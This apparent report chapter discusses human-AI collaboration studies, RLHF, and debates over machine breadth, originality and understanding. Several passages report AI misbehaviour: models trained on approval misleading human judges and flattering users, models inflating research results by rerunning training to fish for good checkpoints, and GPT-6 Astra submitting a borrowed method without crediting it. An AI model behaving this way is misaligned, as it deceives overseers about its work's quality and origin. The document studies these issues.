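Unlike a multiple-choice question, which has one right answer, a shopkeeper's request for advice may produce ten sensible suggestions, only two of which suit the shop. Otis, Clarke and colleagues studied 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs for five months, giving a randomly chosen group access to a business assistant based on GPT-4. The published version of the study, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no clear average effect on revenue or profit. Entrepreneurs who had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with the assistant, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15%.

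The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, so the difference seems to have come from which advice they followed. Cutting prices, for instance, might fill a half-empty café but would only lose money at a full one. The advice is reasonable in general, but its value depends on whether the owner can tell which kind of café they run.

In Riedl and Weidmann's data, by contrast, the AI helped the weakest people most and narrowed the skill gap by about 59%. A weak student who accepts a right answer gets the same mark as a strong student, but a weak entrepreneur may accept a generally sound idea that is wrong for the business. The Kenyan result depends on splitting the sample into groups, so it is less certain than a result for the whole sample, but it fits the argument from users better than any of the medical trials do.

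### Deciding in advance who does what

In the largest trial with a clear gain, the designers had largely decided beforehand how far to trust the AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on about 106,000 Swedish women who had breast screening in 2021 and 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms. In the other group, as Lund University explains, the AI gave a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read them, and it also marked suspicious areas.

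The trial counted cancers that screening found and those that doctors diagnosed later, before the next screening or within two years. Radiologists with AI found 80.5% of them at screening, compared with 73.8% in the control group. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer were correctly cleared, so the higher detection rate did not come from a higher rate of false alarms. Radiologists with AI also had less reading to do. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

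The radiologists still had to judge the marked areas, but they did not have to decide how many people should read each mammogram. Vaccaro and colleagues' update likewise found better results in experiments where people and AI handled different parts of the work, though it can't show that dividing the work caused them. The Swedish trial also doesn't show that the radiologists improved on the AI, because no group of women was screened by AI alone.

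The Swedish trial's result is consistent with the experiment in which wrong suggestions greatly reduced radiologists' accuracy, because the trial measured the net effect of a real system whose advice was presumably right most of the time.

Another way to avoid relying on one user's judgement is to combine answers by a fixed rule. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which mixed groups of people and AI systems were more accurate than either alone, because the two made different kinds of mistakes. Nobody in the group had to know who was right, as in a vote among weak chess players.

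### Training on people's approval

People's judgement also shapes a tool before anyone uses it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters see two answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, a second network that gives each answer a score *r*. They fit the scores so that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is

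1 / (1 + e^−(*r*ᴬ − *r*ᴮ))

They then train the chatbot to give high-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. If the penalty has strength *β*, ideal training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(*r*/*β*), where *r* is the answer's score, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose a hard question has a right answer that sounds hesitant and a wrong one that sounds confident, and 60% of raters prefer the wrong one. The reward model will score the wrong answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. Strong training, like a low temperature, then turns this modest majority into a near certainty. A chatbot that originally gave the right answer 70% of the time will give it only 24% of the time if *β* is 0.2, and 4% if *β* is 0.1.

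Training a chatbot on raters' choices works well when the raters can recognise a good answer. Most people can tell a clear explanation from a muddled one even if they couldn't have written the clear one, so the chatbot can learn to explain things better than they do. But when a wrong answer looks as good as a right one, or better, raters may approve the wrong one.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained models to produce answers people would approve of, then gave people a few minutes to judge whether the models' answers to reading questions and programming problems were correct. The training did not make the models better at the tasks, but people accepted more of their wrong answers. Training on approval can also encourage flattery. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it agreed with users too readily,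 and said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed to the problem.

In the joint-accuracy formula, a more persuasive tool raises *a* and lowers *b*. Suppose *a* goes from 0.7 to 0.9 and *b* from 0.5 to 0.1. If the tool is right 90% of the time, the user's accuracy rises from 82% to 87%, but the user also accepts wrong answers on 9% of all questions instead of 5%. On harder questions, where the tool is right only half the time, the same change lowers the user's accuracy from 59% to 51%. A test of mostly easy questions would therefore show an improvement, even though users did worse on the questions where they most needed to notice mistakes.

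### What changes as tools work more independently

People increasingly hand over whole tasks instead of asking questions one at a time. Anthropic (2026) reported in June that most use of Claude a year earlier had been conversation, but that sessions increasingly consisted of long tasks that Claude carried out as an agent.

Part of the difficulty of asking should disappear. A medical system that reads the patient's records and asks about missing symptoms doesn't depend on the patient to know which details matter. The Bean trial used models from 2024, and newer ones may well lose less at this stage. Users also no longer have to judge each step, so they have fewer chances to reject a correct one. Handing over a task completely is like setting *a* to 1 and *b* to 0, which makes the result as good as the tool. That is an improvement for users who can't tell good steps from bad, if the tool is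 more accurate than they are.

Programming offers some evidence of the change. In early 2025, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. It thinks that developers using AI were probably faster by early 2026 than its earlier estimates suggested, but calls its new data very weak evidence of how much. One problem was that it could not reliably time tasks when a developer had several agents working at once (METR, 2026).

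Choosing the aim does not become easier in the same way. A traveller who asks an agent for the cheapest flight may get one that leaves at five in the morning and has two changes. A better agent would ask about this, or infer from earlier bookings that the traveller likes to sleep, so people will need less skill at stating what they want. But if the traveller hasn't decided how much a night's sleep is worth, the agent has no right answer to discover. Wiener's factory owner set his machines the wrong goal, but there was a right one to find because he knew he wanted profit.

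Somebody also has to decide whether to rely on the tool. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, point out that an organisation where people and AI work together sees only how the combination performs, not how either would have performed alone. In six medical settings that they reanalysed, the combination beat the clinicians alone but not the model alone, while in a programming test designed for collaboration it beat both. An organisation can't assume that its own case resembles either.

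They propose repeating a random selection of tasks with only the person or only the AI, and calculate how to spend a fixed budget on these repeats. The chance of repeating a task should be higher when the result is hard to predict or the comparison is close, and inversely proportional to the square root of the cost. Other things being equal, if repeating a task with an engineer costs 100 times as much as repeating it with an agent, the organisation should repeat tasks with an engineer a tenth as often.

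Judging a tool by its record takes less expertise than assessing each answer. A patient who can't evaluate a diagnosis can still understand that one method was right 77% of the time on similar cases and another 58%. But such records exist only for tasks whose results somebody can check. The Kenyan entrepreneurs had no record of how each suggestion had worked in shops like theirs, so they had to judge for themselves what would suit their business.

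## Whether outperforming people at single tasks makes a machine smarter

Many people who stress how much machines depend on humans accept that a program can beat its makers at Go, or prove a theorem that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. But they don't think this makes the program smarter. Samuel, for example, attributed his program's wins over him to fast but unimaginative analysis.

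Some of these critics think such machines lack breadth, the ability to do well at many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones. Others think they lack originality, the ability to come up with something that didn't come from anyone else. Still others think they lack understanding, which is roughly knowing why an answer is right and why it matters.

All of these objections mix questions of fact with questions about the word "smarter". If two people agree on everything a machine can and can't do but still argue about whether it is smarter than its users, they are arguing about the word. For instance, nobody disputes what a pocket calculator can do, so further tests wouldn't settle whether to call one smart.

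### Breadth

AlphaZero is far better at chess than any person, but it can't do anything except play board games. Today's language models are much less narrow. A critic can reply that these models do well at law exams, programming and chess because their training covered all three, whereas people can also cope with things they have never practised.

One test of this is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation. Players get no instructions, so they have to work out the controls, rules and aim by trying things. The score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with people. When the foundation released the games in March 2026, people could solve all of them and the best models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*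 (2026) gives a score of 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. The setup is the software that shows a model the game and passes on its moves. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that the official version discarded a model's private reasoning after every action and eventually dropped its older actions too. When testers kept the reasoning and condensed the older material instead of deleting it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced a sixth as much output. A person who forgot the reason for each move after making it would also play badly, so some of the early failure probably came from the setup.

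These results are strong evidence against the claim that a machine can do only what it has practised. They are weaker evidence about breadth in general, because the games are small and give quick feedback, and developers had eight months to prepare for games of this kind. Models have done less well at ordinary office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its index of general ability.

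Forecasting covers a wide range of subjects, from elections to car sales. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines (Agence France-Presse, 2026, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*). No AI had won the Cup before.

A high place in the Cup can mean less than it seems, because many entrants answer only a few questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a bot running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came 37th out of 551 entrants in summer 2025. But it also came 37th among the 51 entrants who had answered more than three quarters of the questions, beating only 14 of them.

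In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026) compares the tournament results to exhibition matches, although he works with an AI forecasting company and now thinks the machines are close to the best human forecasters. A year earlier he thought they could not compete. He thinks their judgement is still generally worse than people's, but that judgement matters less than he used to believe, because people often use it in place of analysis they have no time to do. A model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. For one question, the company's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. This is the same explanation Samuel gave, and it leaves open whether the machine was smarter or only faster if a careful person could have reached the same forecast in a week.

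*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a stricter comparison, in which a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answered the same questions. A negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's score per question | Did the professionals win by a statistically significant margin? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
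| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer 2026 result is effectively a tie. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 94% of the time. The professionals still looked stronger one by one, with four of the ten ahead of every bot, so combining forecasts probably helped the bots more. Adding weaker bots did not help, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08. On another test, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar verdict in July. (Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of predicting events.)

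Maguire, Moser and Maguire (2020), in *Are people smarter than machines?*, doubt that tests could ever establish general ability. An observer may ask a machine a limited number of questions and conclude that it can do some job, but another machine could give the same answers and then fail on a question the observer never asked. They conclude that general intelligence is too vague an idea to argue about, and that people should ask how useful a machine is at particular tasks.

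The argument shows that a finite test can't prove general ability, but the same is true of tests for people, and employers still hire people. Passing a test can still be evidence that some failures are rare. A machine that fails 3% of a certain kind of task has only about a 5% chance of passing 100 of them chosen at random. Such a test doesn't measure performance on other kinds of task, so high benchmark scores and poor results on Epoch AI's office work can both be accurate.

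Even with results for every task, people could disagree about whether a machine is smarter than a person. Suppose the machine scores 5 points higher than the person on nine tasks and 60 points lower on a tenth. It wins on most of the tasks, but its average is 1.5 points lower, so the answer depends on whether one counts wins or compares averages.

### Originality

Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine could not originate anything. In 2001 Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci turned her remark into a test, which they named after her. A machine passes the Lovelace Test if it meets these conditions:

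1. It produces some output, such as a story.
2. The output is not a fluke caused by a hardware fault, and comes from a process the machine can repeat.
3. Its makers, or others with the same knowledge and resources, can't explain how it produced the output from its design, its stored knowledge and its basic functions.

Bringsjord and Ferrucci built a program called Brutus that wrote short stories about betrayal. A program passes the Lovelace Test only if its designers cannot explain how it produced its output. A reader might have found the stories creative, but Brutus failed the test because its designers knew how it put them together.

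A maker's failure to explain what a machine does may reveal more about the maker than about the machine. Nobody may know how a neural network decides that a picture shows a cat, but calling a cat a cat is not original. If researchers later worked out how the network did it, the network would go from passing the test to failing it without having changed. The same problem would arise with people, because a full explanation of how a composer's brain produced a melody would not make the melody any less original.

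A defender of the test can point out that it allows the makers time and resources to study the machine. The result then depends on what counts as an explanation. The makers of a language model can say that training adjusted its weights to predict text and that the weights then produced the output. If this is enough, no ordinary program will pass. If they have to explain why the model wrote this story and not another, large models may pass routinely. Under either standard, the test doesn't measure how new or how good the output is.

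The philosopher Margaret Boden separated ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. A schoolchild who works out Pythagoras' theorem alone has had an original idea only in the first sense. This distinction is more useful here because researchers can check for both kinds of novelty.

Epoch AI tested for the first kind by asking Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a way of training language models that would match a recent human invention neither had seen (Owen and Bye, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, 2026). The human method comes from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). In ordinary reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model gets only one score for each attempt, which is a version of Turing's problem with teaching by rewards alone. But a failed program also produces an error message with details of what went wrong. The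 new method lets the model use such feedback to correct its attempt word by word, without a separate teacher.

Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access, and had to improve on a strong existing method. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. Accounting for the slowdown reduced the figure to 15%, and even that smaller gain seems to have come from methods the model already knew. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

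Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping good scores. If a useless method's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points too high. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model).

The follow-up makes this look less clearly like a failure of originality. The newer models' training data probably described the human method. GPT-6 Astra got the best score of any model by partly rebuilding it, and Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up. Neither fully matched the published result, so part of what the first two models lacked was skill at carrying out an idea.

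Other tests had similar results. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had several models compete to improve a training method without internet access, and none found a fundamentally new one. In CRUX, a Princeton project that MINT Research also describes, AI agents wrote papers on unpublished research questions, and the human researchers who had studied the same questions rejected the papers. The *Technical primer* from the AI Security Institute, the UK government's AI testing body, reported at the end of November that AI systems propose and test their own ideas in some projects, while people still choose the priorities and decide which results to follow up.

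In mathematics, AI systems have produced new proofs. The contrast with training experiments may come from the kind of work. A search for a proof of a known conjecture has a fixed target and a checker that gives a definite answer, while a training experiment gives a noisy result after many hours. A critic can add that people stated the conjectures. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician Bessis recalls a theorem that he knew was true as soon as he thought of it, and whose proof he expected to be straightforward. The hard part was sensing that there should be "something like" it and finding the concepts that made it easy to state.

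Whether machines can find such concepts is a factual question, and there is much less evidence about it than about whether they can produce proofs. Calling a proof of somebody else's conjecture original depends mostly on what "original" means. People would credit a mathematician with originality for settling a famous 42-year-old conjecture, so it would be odd to deny a machine that credit only because somebody else had stated the conjecture.

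### Understanding

A newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest and so gets more food, but it has no idea why it does this. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett called this "competence without comprehension". In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), he credited Charles Darwin with showing that evolution could produce skilful designs without understanding anything, and Turing with showing that a machine could do arithmetic perfectly without knowing what arithmetic is.

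Dennett thought that comprehension is made up of competences and comes in degrees, although people quote his phrase "competence without comprehension" to argue that machines are only competent. A pupil who can recite the formula for the area of a triangle understands a little, and understands more if she can also explain it, use it on an odd-shaped field and notice when it doesn't apply. On this view, researchers can test a machine's understanding one competence at a time.

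In 1980, the philosopher John Searle imagined a man in a room who knows no Chinese but follows English instructions for arranging Chinese symbols. He does it so well that people outside think they are writing to a Chinese speaker. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding, however good the answers are. Critics reply that the whole system, including the instructions, might understand Chinese even if the man doesn't. No test score could settle this disagreement, because both sides already accept that the answers are perfect.

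Another argument is that people can do something machines can't. Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms and rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. As Maguire and colleagues recount, J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that people can see that such a statement is true, so they can always do something that a given machine can't. But a person can be sure the statement is true only if they know the axioms are consistent, and people may not know that about a complicated enough system. Turing had also pointed out in 1950 that beating one machine in this way doesn't mean beating all machines at once. He thought there might be people cleverer than any given machine, and then other machines cleverer than those people.

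On Dennett's approach, the evidence as of late 2026 is mixed. Models can prove theorems that take long chains of reasoning. But in Epoch AI's experiment, they described in detail how their training methods worked, though the mechanisms they described did very little. In June, The Washington Post (2026) quoted the AI researcher Sébastien Bubeck, who saw the models' current weakness as understanding, by which he meant knowing why a problem is worth solving. He said that he works on a problem as part of a larger programme, and that "these models don't have broader agendas."

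Understanding was also central to a public dispute that September, when Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accepted that language models can now solve major open problems, but objected to AI companies using such problems as a benchmark, because solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for insight. Solving a famous problem used to be a good proxy, since whoever did it almost certainly had a new idea. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying the idea until students could learn it from a textbook. The medallists fear that machines will produce true statements too quickly for this to happen.

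People can learn a lot from a problem without solving it, as the Fields medallist Tim Gowers did as a child. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about the age of 11. He wrote down the differences between successive cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 have the differences 7, 19, 37 and 61, the differences between those are 12, 18 and 24, and the next step gives 6 and 6. He found that repeatedly taking differences of *n*th powers always leads to a constant, which is *n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1.

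The medallists are concerned with people's understanding rather than the machine's. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) makes this explicit by calling theorems and proofs the "residue" of mathematical work and human understanding its product. So a machine could understand a proof perfectly and still not give mathematicians what they want from it. The declaration is therefore weak support for the claim that machines are less smart than people.

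In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding changes. Mathematicians already rely on theorems they have not fully digested, and some human proofs are too long for any one person to absorb. M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, also agrees about understanding, but points out that universities and journals have spent decades rewarding people for the number of results they publish. He thinks it strange to blame machines for becoming very efficient at producing results.

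Researchers could find out whether mathematicians understand less as machines prove more, though it may take years. But facts alone won't decide how much a loss of understanding matters. The Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026) summarises a talk that July in which Tao asked mathematicians to assume that AI will soon do a reasonable share of their tasks successfully. They would then have to think about their goals and values. According to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, even those who thought AI might surpass people at every mathematical task denied that mathematics would then be "solved".

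### Who gets the credit

When a machine proves a theorem, people also argue about whether the result belongs to the machine, to the people who built it or to the mathematicians whose work it learned from. The answer doesn't affect who performed better. A chess champion can be a much better player than the coach who taught her most of what she knows, even though the coach deserves some of the credit for her success.

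Asking what would have happened without each contributor doesn't divide the credit either. If the proof needed the model, the engineers and a century of earlier papers, removing any one of them would have prevented it. Halpern credits whoever found the algorithm, which is one way to settle the question, but someone could reject that choice without disputing how well the machine performed.

Mathematicians and AI companies have settled on different conventions for authorship. The International Mathematical Union endorses the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (June 2026). According to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026), the declaration reserves credit for people, while OpenAI signs papers as a company and Anthropic lists Claude as the author. They could all agree about which steps a model found and still assign authorship differently.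 Authorship gives credit, but it also identifies someone who can answer for mistakes. That is a reason to list only people, however good the machines become.

Where a model's ideas came from is a question of fact. The Fields medallists complained that companies rush to announce solutions and leave no time to cite earlier work. Owen and Bye found that the models' own write-ups also barely acknowledged existing methods, even when the models' reasoning showed that they had used them. GPT-6 Astra searched its starting code for the name of the human method, then submitted a technique derived from that method without mentioning it. The researchers could trace the idea by reading the record of the model's work. An idea that a model picked up from a paper during training may not show up in such a record, and then it can be very hard to tell whether the model found the idea or remembered it.
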